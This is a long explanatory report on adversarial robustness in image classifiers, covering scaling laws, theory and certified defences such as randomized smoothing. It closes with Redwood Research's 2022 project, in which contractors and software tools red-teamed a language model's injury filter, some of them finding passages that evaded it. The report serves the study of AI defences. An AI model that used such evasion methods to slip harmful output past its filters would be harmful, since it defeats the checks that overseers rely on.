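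| Benchmark | Models | Mean clean accuracy | Mean robust accuracy | Gap to best ordinary model | Gap to similar design |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ 8/255 | 98 | 87.49% | 53.44% | −12.01 points | −7.59 points |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ2 0.5 | 20 | 91.79% | 76.36% | −7.71 points | −3.50 points |
| CIFAR-100, ℓ∞ 8/255 | 38 | 66.61% | 32.12% | −29.47 points | −17.47 points |
| ImageNet, ℓ∞ 4/255 | 30 | 73.12% | 46.69% | −17.88 points | −8.52 points |

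CIFAR-100 has the same kind of small photographs as CIFAR-10, but in 100 classes. Comparing an adversarially trained model with an ordinary model of similar design gives a better estimate of how much clean accuracy adversarial training loses than comparing it with the best ordinary models, some of which are much larger or learned from enormous private collections of images. This comparison is also rough, because for about half the models nobody had published a clean accuracy for exactly the same design, so it uses a related one. With exact matches only, the average gaps range from 4.0 points on CIFAR-10 with ℓ2 attacks to 14.0 on CIFAR-100.

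The most robust models lose less clean accuracy than the average robust model, but the loss still matters when choosing a classifier. The ten most robust CIFAR-10 models at ℓ∞ 8/255 average 93.65% clean accuracy, 5.85 points below the best ordinary model. On 200 images, an ordinary model with 99.5% accuracy makes one mistake, and the record-holding robust model, with 93.6%, makes about 13. On ImageNet, the ten most robust models are 13 points behind the best ordinary one, although the average clean accuracy of new robust models rose from 62.6% in 2019 to 77.4% in 2024.

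### What more computation would buy

Bartoldson and colleagues wanted to know whether robust accuracy was low simply because nobody had spent enough on training. They used scaling laws, formulas that people fit to many training runs and then use to predict the results of larger ones. They trained eight sizes of network, from 6 million to 316 million parameters, on between 5 million and 100 million generated images. One of their formulas for the loss is

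L = A/N^α + B/D^β + E

where N is the number of parameters, D is the number of training images, and the other letters are constants to fit. Enlarging the network shrinks the first term and adding images shrinks the second, but E stays however large both become. B and E also depend on how closely the generated images resemble real ones. Once fitted, the formula gave accurate predictions for images from two generators that the researchers had left out of the fitting.

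Training computation is roughly proportional to the size of the network times the number of training images. With good generated images, increasing both at about the same rate lowers the loss with the least computation. A hundredfold increase in computation is therefore best used for a network about ten times larger and about ten times as many images.

Bartoldson and colleagues predict that robust accuracy would level off near 90% even with unlimited training images as good as the real ones. They also put human performance at about 90%, and estimate that a model would need roughly 10³⁰ operations to match it. Their record-setting model needed more than 10²¹, so matching humans would take up to a billion times as much computation. They estimate that this would take 25,000 of the leading AI chips of the time about 3,000 years.

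These predictions apply to one family of networks and one training recipe, and they extrapolate far beyond the runs they are based on. A better recipe would change the constants, and MeanSparse added about 1.6 points almost immediately without a larger training run. So the 10³⁰ figure is best read as the compute needed to reach human level by scaling up the 2024 method. Bartoldson and colleagues similarly conclude that progress will need better algorithms and network designs. They attribute the 90% ceiling to the test images rather than the training method.

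### Images that no longer fit their labels

AutoAttack fooled their best network on 2,629 of the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images. Three people and GPT-4 labelled the attacked versions of these images, and the people also rated their confidence as high or low. The people then labelled the unaltered versions. Their average accuracy was 25% lower on the attacked images than on the unaltered ones.

To estimate human accuracy on the whole attacked test set, Bartoldson and colleagues assumed that people would get the other 7,371 images right. This gave an average of 90.46%, close to the level at which their scaling laws flatten out. GPT-4 would have scored 85.31%.

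They counted an attacked image as valid if at least two of the four raters chose its original label, or if one did so with high confidence. This rule made 727 images invalid, about 7% of the test set. For 39% of the invalid images, most raters gave the same wrong answer as the network, so the attack had in effect turned one animal or vehicle into another. The rest no longer showed anything clear. Excluding the invalid images raises the network's robust accuracy from 73.71% to 79.49% and estimated human accuracy to 96.46%.

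This undermines the assumption that a radius of 8/255 is too small to change what a picture shows. It works well for ordinary networks, which an attacker can fool with changes that mean nothing to a person. Robust networks resist many of those changes, so the attacks that still succeed are more likely to alter the picture in ways that people notice too.

On these figures, a perfect score on the benchmark would be about 90%. Bad test images account for roughly 10 of the 26 points between the 2024 network and 100%, and the other 16 or 17 are the network's own errors. The split is approximate because there were only three human raters, all from the research team. The attack was designed to fool the network, so the 90% does not show how well people would do against images designed to fool them.

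### Does robustness have to cost accuracy?

Some researchers have looked for the source of the difficulty in the data. Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, constructed a simple problem in which no classifier can be both very accurate and very robust. The label y is +1 or −1 with equal probability. The first feature matches the label 95% of the time. Each of the other d features is mostly noise, drawn from a normal distribution with mean ηy and standard deviation 1, where η is very small.

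Suppose there are 10,000 weak features and η is 0.03. Each one alone is almost useless, but their average has a standard deviation of only 0.01, so it is centered three standard deviations from zero on the correct side. A classifier that uses the average is right more than 99% of the time. An attacker who can change every feature by up to 0.06 can move each weak feature against the label, which shifts the center of the average from 0.03 to −0.03 and cuts accuracy to below 1%. The first feature is +1 or −1, so a change of 0.06 can't flip its sign, and a classifier that uses only that feature is 95% accurate with or without the attack.

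A better classifier can't avoid this problem. To get above 95%, a classifier has to be right on some examples whose first feature is misleading, which requires relying on the weak features. But after an attack, an example with a correct first feature looks exactly like an unaltered example of the other class with a misleading one. A classifier that gets the unaltered example right must therefore get the attacked one wrong, and examples with a correct first feature are 19 times as common. Tsipras and colleagues proved that any classifier with clean accuracy of at least 1 − δ has robust accuracy of at most 19δ in this case. With 99% clean accuracy, robust accuracy is at most 19%, no matter how much data the classifier is trained on.

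The result depends on the assumption that the strong feature is wrong 5% of the time and no other robust feature can make up for it. This may not hold for photographs, which people seem to classify both accurately and robustly. Tsipras and colleagues reply that people do worse than networks on some benchmarks, possibly because networks use fragile features that people ignore. They add that even if a classifier can be both accurate and robust, adversarial training may still reduce accuracy by stopping current networks from using those features.

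The CIFAR-10 record only partly supports this theory. Clean accuracy rose from 87.3% in 2017 to 95.76% in 2025, while robust accuracy rose from 45.8% to 74.97%, so more data and larger models could recover much of the accuracy that the first robust networks lost. The wider gaps on CIFAR-100 and ImageNet could still reflect a real conflict between clean and robust accuracy.

### Does it take more data?

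Schmidt and colleagues noticed that an adversarially trained network resisted attacks on nearly all its CIFAR-10 training images but only 47% of the test images. Ordinary networks rarely overfit so badly on such datasets. To explain this overfitting, they studied two classes that form clouds of points in d dimensions, one centred on a point θ and the other on −θ. Each coordinate has a lot of noise and a small signal, but the signal adds up across all d coordinates. A classifier can reach 99% clean accuracy from a single labelled example by multiplying each coordinate of a new point by the matching coordinate of the example, adding up the results, and using the sign of the total.

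An attacker who can change every coordinate by ε can shift the classifier's weighted sum by ε × Σ|wᵢ|, where the wᵢ are its weights. When the classifier is trained on one example, most of each weight is noise, all of which the attacker can exploit. Averaging n examples shrinks the noise by a factor of √n, and the classifier becomes robust once n exceeds some multiple of ε²√d, where d is the number of coordinates. Schmidt and colleagues proved that no learning method can succeed with many fewer examples, and with too few, robust accuracy is barely above chance.

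The requirement grows with image size. The square root of d is about 55 for CIFAR-10 and 388 for a 224 × 224 pixel ImageNet photograph. Photographs are not simple clouds of points, so these figures don't predict how many more images researchers need.

The amount of extra training data needed for robustness also depends on the type of image. In a second model, where every coordinate is +1 or −1, a classifier needs no extra data if it rounds each value first. MNIST digits are nearly all black or white, so a small change rarely moves a pixel across the rounding threshold. CIFAR-10's colour photographs have many values in between, which helps explain why MNIST was so much easier.

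The later success of generated images fits this theory well. But the scaling laws suggest that even with unlimited images, networks of any practical size would still perform worse than humans.

Hanneke and Shaeiri (2026), in *Adversarially Robust PAC Learning with Optimal VC Rates*, have since proved that the number of examples needed to guarantee a robust classifier on any kind of data is the same as for an ordinary classifier, up to a constant factor. Despite the apparent conflict, this is compatible with the result from Schmidt and colleagues, because they chose data on which ordinary learning needs unusually few examples, while Hanneke and Shaeiri compared the worst cases for each kind of learning.

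The newer proof also uses a different method. Hanneke and Shaeiri train many classifiers, each on a random selection of about half the examples, and combine their votes. An idealised form of adversarial training instead picks the single classifier with the fewest robust errors on the training set, which can fail in theory even when a perfect classifier is available. Hanneke and Shaeiri suggest trying something similar to their voting method on real networks, where training even one robust model already takes a lot of compute.

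### Too many images count as a cat

Salvatore and colleagues offer a geometric explanation. For each class, they consider all the images that a network assigns to it with more than 90% confidence. They sample this set by starting from random noise and adjusting it until the network is confident enough. Then they measure how many independent directions the samples vary in, using

(Σλ)² / Σλ²

where each λ is the amount of variation in one direction. If the samples vary equally in k directions and not at all in the others, the result is k.

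The images that an ordinary CIFAR-10 network classifies as cats with high confidence vary in about 3,060 of the 3,072 possible dimensions, while real photographs of a single class vary in about 10. Most of these images look like noise to a person. Salvatore and colleagues call the difference "exponential misalignment", because volume usually grows exponentially with dimension. If the "cat" images fill nearly the whole space, a photograph of a dog is always close to one of them, so an attacker needs only a small change to make the network classify it as a cat.

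They illustrate this with ellipsoids in place of the real sets. The average squared distance from a random point is about 500 to a low-dimensional ellipsoid and about 50 to one that fills all 3,072 dimensions. Even the smaller figure means a distance of about 7, four times the length of the largest change that an ℓ∞ radius of 8/255 allows. So the toy model shows how dimension affects distance, but it does not by itself account for real adversarial examples.

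The stronger evidence is a comparison of 18 CIFAR-10 networks. The more robust ones had lower-dimensional sets, although the most robust were still at about 250. Some of their samples looked like the right animal, but only in their lowest-dimensional classes. For example, one network's set for deer had a dimension of 80, and its samples were recognisable. Salvatore and colleagues conclude that a network cannot be truly robust until its dimensions come down to roughly those of real images. But the correlation does not show which causes which, and adversarial training may produce both. A more direct test would be to train networks specifically to lower the dimension, which was not done for any of the 18.

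Reznik and colleagues compared robust networks with people. They took their four ImageNet networks in pairs and used an image generator to search for pictures that the two networks confidently labeled differently, for example as a lion and a golden retriever. Sixty people then chose between the two labels. The majority choice of the other participants predicted a person's answer about 86% of the time, but each network matched people's answers only 49% to 51% of the time.

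That result is less bad than it sounds, because the two networks in a pair always give opposite answers. A person must agree with exactly one of them, so the average across the four had to be about 50%. The result does show that no network was consistently closer to people than the others. A fairer test involved 17 other robust networks that were not used to make the pictures. They agreed with people 67.3% of the time, while people agreed with one another 81.3% of the time. Reznik and colleagues made the pictures to provoke disagreement, so the gap on ordinary photographs is probably smaller.

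## Certified robustness

A better attack can lower an adversarially trained network's measured robust accuracy, but not its certified accuracy. A certificate is a proof for a single image that covers every attack within a stated ball around it, including attacks not yet invented. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, present such proofs as a way out of the "cat-and-mouse game" between defences and attacks. The proof does not cover changes outside the ball, such as rotating the image or sticking a patch on it.

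### Tracing the ball through a network

The most direct way to get a proof is to work out everything the network could do with the images in the ball. Exact methods either find an adversarial example or prove that none exists. According to Cohen and colleagues, as of 2019 none of these methods worked on networks with more than about 100,000 internal signals, and researchers had to train even networks of that size in a way that limited what they could learn.

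Bound propagation is faster because it calculates only conservative bounds. It starts with the range the attacker can give each colour value, then calculates a range for every signal, layer by layer. For example, if two signals, a and b, each lie between 0.4 and 0.6, a signal in the next layer that computes 2a − b must lie between 0.2 and 0.8. If the lower bound on the correct class's score is above the upper bound on every other class's score, no attack in the ball can succeed.

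The ranges are often wider than necessary because the simplest version of the method ignores connections between signals. If two signals both equal a, their difference is always zero, but the calculation gives a range from −0.2 to 0.2. These errors build up from layer to layer, so a large network may be robust without the method being able to prove it. Researchers can train a network to keep the ranges narrow, but this tends to weaken the network. *Dual Randomized Smoothing* (Sun, Mao and Vechev, 2025) still described methods with exact guarantees as scaling poorly to large models.

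### Randomized smoothing

Cohen and colleagues used a method that never looks inside the network. Randomized smoothing takes any classifier f and builds a new classifier g out of its answers to noisy copies of an image:

1. Choose a noise level σ.
2. Make many copies of the image x, and add random noise from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation σ to every colour value.
3. Run f on each copy and count the answers as votes. The answer of g is the class with the most votes.
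4. From the counts, calculate a lower bound pA on the winning class's true share of the vote, and an upper bound pB on the share of any other class.
5. Compute the certified radius, R = (σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(pA) − Φ⁻¹(pB)).

Here Φ(z) is the probability that a draw from the standard normal distribution is below z, and Φ⁻¹ converts a probability back into z. For example, Φ⁻¹(0.9) is about 1.28 and Φ⁻¹(0.1) is about −1.28. If σ = 0.5, pA = 0.9 and pB = 0.1, then R = 0.25 × 2.56, or about 0.64. No change to the image with ℓ2 length below 0.64 can alter g's answer.

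The method works because an attacker who changes x by δ only shifts the whole cloud of noisy copies by δ. As *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* (2026) explains, the clouds around two nearby images overlap heavily, so the votes cannot differ much. To find out how much, Cohen and colleagues looked for the worst possible f, the one that gives the winning class a share of pA on the original image but loses the most votes when the cloud moves. In the two-class case it has a flat boundary at right angles to the attack, and the winning class's share after the attack is

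Φ(Φ⁻¹(pA) − ‖δ‖/σ),

where ‖δ‖ is the ℓ2 length of the change. In the example, a change of length 0.5 reduces the share from 90% to Φ(1.28 − 1), or 61%, so the answer stays the same. At 0.64 the share reaches 50%. Beyond that point the worst f really would change its answer, so nobody can prove a larger radius from the vote shares alone.

Another group had already proposed randomized smoothing, with a looser proof that certified 16% of ImageNet images at an ℓ2 radius of 0.5. Cohen and colleagues certified 49% at the same radius. Their proof holds for any base classifier, so they could use a network large enough for ImageNet, which no certified method without smoothing had done.

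### The cost of sampling

Nobody can calculate the vote shares of a neural network exactly, so Cohen and colleagues estimated them. They used 100 noisy copies to guess the winning class and another 100,000 to find a lower bound on its share, and set pB to 1 − pA. Because the bound is statistical, a certificate has at most a 0.1% chance of being wrong.

Certifying one ImageNet image took 110 seconds on a graphics card of the time, and a CIFAR-10 image took 15 seconds. At that rate, certifying the 50,000 ImageNet validation images would take more than 1,500 hours on one card, as *RRISE* (2026) points out. Getting an answer without a certificate took only 0.15 seconds per image with 100 copies, but the vote was too close to decide on 12% of images. With 10,000 copies, it was too close on only 1%.

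The number of copies also limits the radius. Even if all 100,000 get the same label, the lower bound on the share is only about 99.993%, so the radius can't exceed roughly 3.8σ. More noise raises this limit but makes the copies harder to classify. Sun and colleagues tested the same CIFAR-10 system at different noise levels, with 10,000 copies per image. At σ = 0.25, it had 86.6% clean accuracy and certified no images at a radius of 1. At σ = 1, it certified 19.3% of images at that radius, but clean accuracy fell to 48.0%.

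In randomized smoothing, the noise level σ can vary between images as long as it stays constant within the certified ball, and a proof of this has been checked by computer in Lean. A second smoothed network chooses σ for each image, which increases certification time from about 14 to 23 seconds. The best version of this system has 70.5% clean accuracy and still certifies some images at a radius of 2.5, but at a radius of 0.5 it does worse than the system with σ fixed at 0.25.

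### Certified accuracy since 2019

Ordinary classifiers do badly on noisy images, so Cohen and colleagues trained theirs on noisy ones. Later researchers added a step that removes the noise before classification. Carlini, who had broken many defences, used this approach with Tramèr, Kolter and others in *(Certified!!) Adversarial Robustness for Free!* (2022), which combines an existing diffusion model with an existing classifier. Diffusion models learn to remove normally distributed noise from images, the same kind of noise that smoothing adds.

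*DensePure* (Xiao, Chen and colleagues, 2022) went further by denoising each noisy copy 40 times with different random seeds and taking a vote among the results. It certified 77.8% of ImageNet images at an ℓ2 radius of 0.5 and 54.6% at 1.5.

FAR.AI, an AI safety research nonprofit, quotes these figures in *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023), the post that rated robustness as having low to medium tractability. But the post gives the radii as 0.5/255 and 1.5/255, which are 255 times too small and make the guarantee look far weaker than it is. Xiao and colleagues use the same scale as Cohen and colleagues, who state that 0.5 equals 127/255. The post is still right that a change of this size can be invisible, since a change of 1.5 spread evenly over an ImageNet photograph moves each colour value by about one level out of 255.

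The table shows certified accuracy on ImageNet. The 2020 row and the first 2022 row come from a comparison in *Confidence-aware Denoised Fine-tuning of Off-the-shelf Models for Certified Robustness* (2024), whose own method is in the 2024 row. The last row is from *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift* (2025), in which Hedayatnia, Tavassolipour and colleagues trained the classifier on the images that the denoiser handles worst. Researchers report the result at the best noise level for each radius, so one row can describe several classifiers. Clean accuracy is for the classifier used at a radius of 0.5.

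| Year | Method | Clean | ℓ2 0.5 | ℓ2 1.0 | ℓ2 1.5 | ℓ2 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | Training on noisy images (Cohen and colleagues) | 67% | 49% | 37% | 29% | 19% |
| 2020 | Training to enlarge the certified radius | 68% | 57% | 43% | 31% | 25% |
| 2022 | Diffusion model as denoiser, one pass | 82.8% | 71.1% | 54.3% | 38.1% | 29.5% |
| 2022 | Votes among 40 denoised versions (Xiao and colleagues) | 84.0% | 77.8% | 67.0% | 54.6% | 42.2% |
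| 2024 | Fine-tuning on denoised images that kept their content | 81.1% | 71.9% | 60.1% | 45.8% | 39.4% |
| 2025 | Fine-tuning on the worst denoised images (Hedayatnia and colleagues) | 79% | 74% | 64% | 56% | 40% |

Small differences in the table mean little. Hedayatnia and colleagues certified only 100 ImageNet images, so their 74% could easily be off by several points. Although a certificate for a particular image and classifier is permanent, a method's average depends heavily on the classifier and on how much computation researchers use. *DiffSmooth* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2023) reported 53.0% at a radius of 1.5 for another diffusion method. *Robust Representation Consistency Model via Contrastive Denoising* (2025) reported only 28.2% when that method was rerun with a different classifier. A rerun of DensePure with a smaller classifier and five votes instead of 40 reached 23.0%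 and took 52 minutes per image.

Certified accuracy at radii of 0.5 and 1.0 has not clearly improved since 2022, but certificates now take much less compute. The same 2025 paper describes a single network that both denoises and classifies images. It certified 64.0% of images at a radius of 0.5 and 40.0% at 1.5, in under two minutes per image. *Certified Robustness from Approximate Gaussian Mixture Structures in Pretrained Latent Spaces* (2026) offers an alternative that runs 9 to 12 times faster than diffusion methods, though diffusion methods remained the most accurate on ImageNet.

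On CIFAR-10, certified accuracy at an ℓ2 radius of 0.25 rose from 61% in 2019 to 80.3% in 2024, and at a radius of 1.0 it rose from 22% to 46.6% in 2025. At a radius of 0.5, the one-pass diffusion method reached 65.5% certified accuracy after fine-tuning, while adversarially trained networks average 76% accuracy under attack. Some of the difference is probably real robustness that smoothing can't prove.

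### Networks that cannot change quickly

Another kind of certificate needs only one run of the network and has no sampling error. Let f(x) be the top class's score minus a rival's. If moving the image a distance r can change f by at most K × r, where K is called a Lipschitz constant, the rival cannot overtake the top class within a distance of f(x)/K. With a lead of 0.3 and K = 1, the certified radius is 0.3.

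Nearly every standard network without attention layers has such a constant, but training doesn't reveal its value, as *Lipschitz Thinking* (2026) explains. Multiplying the layers' constants together gives an upper limit, but it can be too high to be useful. Thirty layers that can each stretch a change by a factor of 1.5 give a limit of about 190,000, even if no change ever grows that much. Researchers therefore build layers from orthogonal matrices, which rotate signals without stretching them, so that the whole network's constant is 1.

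Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026), in *LipNeXt*, found a way to keep the matrices orthogonal during training with less computation. They used it to train networks with up to 2 billion parameters, far more than most earlier networks of this type. On CIFAR-10, their networks certified 81.7% of images at an ℓ2 radius of 36/255 (about 0.14), compared with roughly 62% for the best networks of 2021. Some of the gain came from training on generated images. On ImageNet, their networks certified 41.2% of images at that radius and 22.4% at a radius of 1, compared with 14.2% for an earlier network at a radius of 1. Smoothing certifies around three times as many images at a radius of 1, but accuracy was still improving as Hu and colleagues enlarged their networks.

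### How little a radius guarantees per pixel

An ℓ2 radius limits the combined size of all the changes to an image, so it guarantees very little against an attacker who changes every value at once. If all d values in an image change by the same amount, a radius of r covers a change of at most r/√d to each.

An ImageNet photograph has a √d of about 388, so an ℓ2 radius of 0.5 guarantees robustness to changes of only 0.0013 per value, a third of one level out of 255. The standard ℓ∞ radius for ImageNet is 4 levels, about 12 times as large. A certificate would need an ℓ2 radius of 6.1 to cover that whole ball. Xiao and colleagues certified 25.8% of images at a radius of 3, the largest they report.

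CIFAR-10 images are smaller, but the result is similar. An ℓ2 ball needs a radius of 1.74 to cover the standard ℓ∞ ball of radius 8/255, and Sun and colleagues' best system certified 8.8% of images at a radius of 1.75. Adversarial training reaches 75% accuracy against actual attacks within the ℓ∞ ball.

Cohen and colleagues suspected that some other type of noise would naturally suit other perturbation balls. In February 2020 three papers gave reasons to doubt this for ℓ∞:

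- Blum, Dick and colleagues (2020), in *Random Smoothing Might be Unable to Certify ℓ∞ Robustness for High-Dimensional Images*, proved that any noise able to certify an ℓ∞ radius of ε for every classifier must have an average square of at least some constant times dε²(1 − δ)/δ², for 99% of the colour values. Here δ is the gap between the scores of the top two classes. The noise therefore has to grow in proportion to √d.
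- *Curse of Dimensionality on Randomized Smoothing for Certifiable Robustness* (2020) shows that normally distributed noise is already about as good as any noise drawn independently for each value, in terms of how the certificate shrinks as d grows.
- Yang, Duan and colleagues (2020), in *Randomized Smoothing of All Shapes and Sizes*, proved that a method that uses only the vote shares cannot certify a useful share of images at an ℓ∞ radius above some multiple of 1/√d, when d is large. For an ImageNet photograph 1/√d is two-thirds of one level.

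If f labels 99% of the noisy copies correctly, the formula for R gives a σ of about 2.6 for an ℓ2 radius of 6.1. This noise level is more than two and a half times the difference between black and white.

Larger images tolerate more noise, as Cohen and colleagues pointed out. Enlarging an image fourfold along each side repeats every original value 16 times, and averaging the 16 copies cuts the noise to a quarter. So σ and the certified radius can both be four times as large. But √d is also four times as large, so the guarantee per value doesn't change.

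The best ℓ∞ certificates from smoothing still come from converting ℓ2 ones, according to *Adversarial Detection for Pre-trained Classifiers via Lipschitz-Margin Analysis with Certification* (2026). *Mitigating the Curse of Dimensionality for Certified Robustness via Dual Randomized Smoothing* (2024) proposes easing the problem by adding the noise in a space with fewer dimensions, but its guarantee is also for ℓ2. The impossibility results assume that the certificate relies on vote shares and must hold for any classifier, so they do not apply to methods such as bound propagation, which uses the network's weights.

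### Tractability of the narrow problem

Certifying ImageNet classifiers at an ℓ2 radius of 0.5 turned out to be quite tractable. Certified accuracy rose from 16% before the tighter proof to more than 70% in 2022. Each certificate has a small chance of being wrong because of sampling error, but otherwise no new attack can overturn these results. Researchers did not have to spend years finding out which results were real, as they did with empirical defences.

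Progress in certified robustness came only partly from more work on certification. The large gains of 2022 depended on diffusion models and classifiers that other people had built for other purposes, and some of those classifiers were trained on much larger image collections. Doubling the number of researchers working on certification might not have brought those gains much sooner.

The ℓ∞ limit is a rare case of intractability in the strongest sense, where researchers have proved that something can't be done. The proof covers only certification from vote shares, so a classifier could be robust in the ℓ∞ ball even if this method can't certify it. Researchers who want a larger guarantee have to use more information about the network. Bound propagation does this, but it works only on smaller models.

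FAR.AI's post treated DensePure as an example of modest progress because its 77.8% certified accuracy was well below the 91.0% clean accuracy of the best ordinary classifier. That is a reasonable measure of the remaining gap, but the post also makes a more serious objection, that real attackers are not limited to small changes to pixels. A larger certified radius would not stop most of their other attacks.

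## Redwood Research's injury classifier, 2022

In mid-2021 Redwood Research, then a new nonprofit, began a project in which the attacker could write any text, rather than being confined to a perturbation ball. Redwood gave the defence one simple goal, which was that a language model continuing stories must never write a sentence in which somebody gets hurt.

Injury stood in for a catastrophe that a future AI system might cause with a single action. In *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability*, Ziegler, Nix and colleagues (2022) assume that people can check a system's behaviour carefully during training but can't check everything it does after release. A developer might pay people to read tens of thousands of outputs, for example, but not hundreds of millions. So the system has to avoid the catastrophe without supervision while still doing its ordinary job well.

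An image classifier has to label every picture correctly, but Redwood's system could wrongly reject some harmless sentences because it could generate others to replace them.

### The story task

Each prompt was three sentences from a fan fiction story. A generator, a language model with 2.7 billion parameters, wrote a fourth sentence. A separate classifier with 304 million parameters then scored the result from 0 to 1. If the score was above a threshold, the system discarded the sentence and the generator tried again, up to 100 times.

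A sentence counted as a failure if it introduced a new injury to a living person or animal, or showed that an earlier injury was worse than the prompt suggested. The injury had to be at least as bad as a bruise or a cut, and illness and death also counted. No program could apply this definition reliably, so people had to read every example.

The researchers first trained the classifier on 166,210 passages that contractors had labelled. About 10% contained injuries, because the team had picked out violent passages on purpose. Three rounds of adversarial training followed, each with a new source of failures:

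- Contractors wrote 1,492 passages by hand, trying to describe an injury that the classifier would miss.
- GPT-3, a larger language model, paraphrased passages from the first round, which gave 12,514 more.
- Contractors rewrote violent passages with the help of software that suggested changes, which gave 4,904 more.

People labelled all of these passages, and the team trained a new classifier after each round. The team removed an ordinary passage from the training data for each new one it added, so any improvement came from the kind of data, not the amount.

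The team also tried training a language model to write the attacks, but its output had little variety and often consisted of harmless text that a classifier had wrongly rejected. Automating the attack also has a more basic difficulty. Software can easily change a passage until the classifier accepts it, but somebody then has to check that the passage still describes an injury. Daniel Ziegler, who led the project, points out in the interview *Training for Very High Reliability with Daniel Ziegler* (Filan, 2022) that a model that could do this check should have been the classifier in the first place.

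### A strict filter cost very little

A classifier that rejects everything never lets an injury through, so the team needed to measure how much filtering reduced the quality of the text. Contractors compared filtered and unfiltered continuations of the same prompt and picked the better one, with a tie counting as half a win for each. A score of 50% means that filtering did not reduce quality. The team then used the lowest threshold that kept the lower bound of the score's 95% confidence interval above 48%.

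That threshold was about 0.002, so the system could reject any sentence the classifier scored above that. The table shows the results for the four classifiers on ordinary story prompts.

| Training data | Injuries missed, out of 2,447 | Harmless sentences rejected | Quality score | Estimated injuries in filtered output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary passages only | 2 | 25.5% | 49.3% | 0.0030% |
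| Plus handwritten attacks | 3 | 27.0% | 49.6% | 0.0049% |
| Plus paraphrases | 2 | 27.8% | 49.2% | 0.0034% |
| Plus tool-assisted rewrites | 2 | 24.5% | 49.4% | 0.0022% |

Rejecting a quarter of harmless inputs barely affected quality, because a story can continue in many equally good ways. The same rejection rate would ruin an image classifier. The main drawback was extra computation, because the filter rejected 50–60% of the sentences the generator proposed and the system needed two or more attempts on average. Ziegler agreed with Filan that a task with fewer good answers, such as writing a story with a particular ending, would probably not allow such a strict threshold.

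The last column needs a correction because the system fails more often on violent prompts than a simple count suggests. Suppose the classifier accepts only 5% of the sentences the generator writes for a prompt, and a fifth of the accepted sentences contain a missed injury. Only 1% of the generator's sentences for that prompt contain a missed injury, but the system keeps generating sentences until the classifier accepts one, so it fails 20% of the time. Ziegler and colleagues therefore weighted each accepted sentence by 1/p, where p is the share of sentences the classifier accepts for that prompt.

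Without a filter, about 2.4% of the generator's sentences contained a new injury. Before any adversarial training, the first classifier cut this to about 0.003%. The later classifiers were not measurably better. The estimated rate for the last one was 0.0022%, with a confidence interval from 0 to 0.0056% that overlaps almost completely with the interval for the first.

Detecting a real difference would have taken a much larger test. The team labelled 100,033 test passages at least twice each and found only two or three misses per classifier, so finding 30 would have taken over a million passages. The test was also narrower than the team intended, because they had mistakenly trained the generator on only the first part of an alphabetical archive. As a result, it wrote a lot about Alex Rider, a fictional teenage spy, and injuries in spy stories may be easier or harder to spot than those in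 other fiction.

### Measuring robustness in minutes

At a failure rate of 0.003%, the first system would describe an injury about once in 33,000 sentences, but a contractor trying to fool its classifier needed 13 minutes. Good results on ordinary inputs are therefore weak evidence that a system will hold up under attack.

Robust accuracy would not have been much use either, because an attacker with no limits on the text or the number of tries will eventually beat any imperfect classifier, so every classifier would score close to zero. The time an attacker needs can still distinguish a weak classifier from a stronger one. The table gives the average minutes contractors took to find a failure, with 95% confidence intervals.

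| | Without software tools | With software tools |
|---|---|---|
| Before adversarial training | 20 (16–24) | 13 (12–14) |
| After all three rounds | 44 (31–67) | 26 (24–29) |

Adversarial training roughly doubled the time in both cases. In a longer test with the tools, contractors attacked a randomly chosen classifier each day without knowing which one, and other people confirmed that their examples described injuries. Each successive classifier took longer to beat, and the last again took about twice as long as the first.

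The tools, however, cancelled most of this gain. A contractor with tools needed 26 minutes to beat the final classifier, only six minutes more than a contractor without tools needed to beat the original. Like robust accuracy, attacker time is an upper bound, since a better attacker may be faster.

Adversarial training did not seem to create new weaknesses. The final classifier caught most of the attacks that had fooled earlier classifiers, and the attacks that fooled it usually fooled the earlier ones too.

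The remaining failures also looked milder. One researcher rated ten passages that had fooled each classifier, without knowing which classifier each passage had fooled. The worst for the original classifier made clear that a character had lost a hand, while the worst for the final one only implied that a character's father had died. But the failures looked milder partly because of how contractors searched for them. When the researchers attacked the final classifier themselves, they found blatant failures. One passage, which took about 40 minutes to find, explicitly described a character's violent death, and the classifier scored it 0.10%, below every threshold in use.

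### What the team took back

That example comes from *Takeaways from our robust injury classifier project* (dmz, 2022), which Ziegler posted under his username about four months after the paper first appeared. The team had hoped to build a system that, as far as anyone could tell, never produced an injury. Ziegler wrote that it had fallen "well short" of that target, that the original announcement had been "too positive", and that the team regretted giving a misleading impression.

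Ziegler suspected that much of the measured gain came from the classifier learning to recognise the style of the contractors' attacks. If so, attacks in a different style might work as well as before, much as PGD still defeated image networks trained against a one-step attack. A follow-up check found that the classifier had not learned much even from its own adversarial training data. With an ordinary threshold of 0.5 instead of the strict one, it accepted more than 99% of the tool-assisted rewrites held back for validation, although people had labelled most rewrites of this kind as injuries. He thought the model was too small to learn much from about 6,000 examples.

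Some of the problems came from the instructions. The team had told contractors to push the classifier's score as low as possible while keeping an injury in the text, so the contractors looked for borderline cases. The people labelling the test passages disagreed on 10.2% of the attacks but on only 0.4% of ordinary passages. Ziegler would have rewarded contractors for finding the most blatant failures and retrained the classifier much more often. During the last round the team had updated it only once, so contractors could keep reusing the same few tricks.

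In the interview with Filan, he also said that he would have tested the classifier against a narrow definition of injury and trained it on a wider one, to leave a safety margin. Redwood had used the wide definition for both, so the classifier could fail the test on a sentence that reasonable people might call harmless.

Ziegler's last change was meant to make the task more like the dangers that Redwood cared about. A small model could miss an injury because it misunderstood the story. A bigger model would probably make fewer such mistakes, but researchers would learn little about safety from that. Ziegler preferred tasks that a system could fail only by doing something skilled, such as hacking the data centre it runs in. He also expected such tasks to be more tractable, since a system can avoid a skilled action just by not taking it.

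In *The inaugural Redwood Research podcast*, released in January 2026, Buck Shlegeris, a co-author of the paper, said the project had gone "surprisingly badly". He blamed the overstatement partly on pressure to look competent while Redwood was competing for staff with Anthropic, another new AI company. He also thought Redwood should have started with a one-month project, so that beginners' mistakes would have had smaller consequences.

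### What a doubling says about tractability

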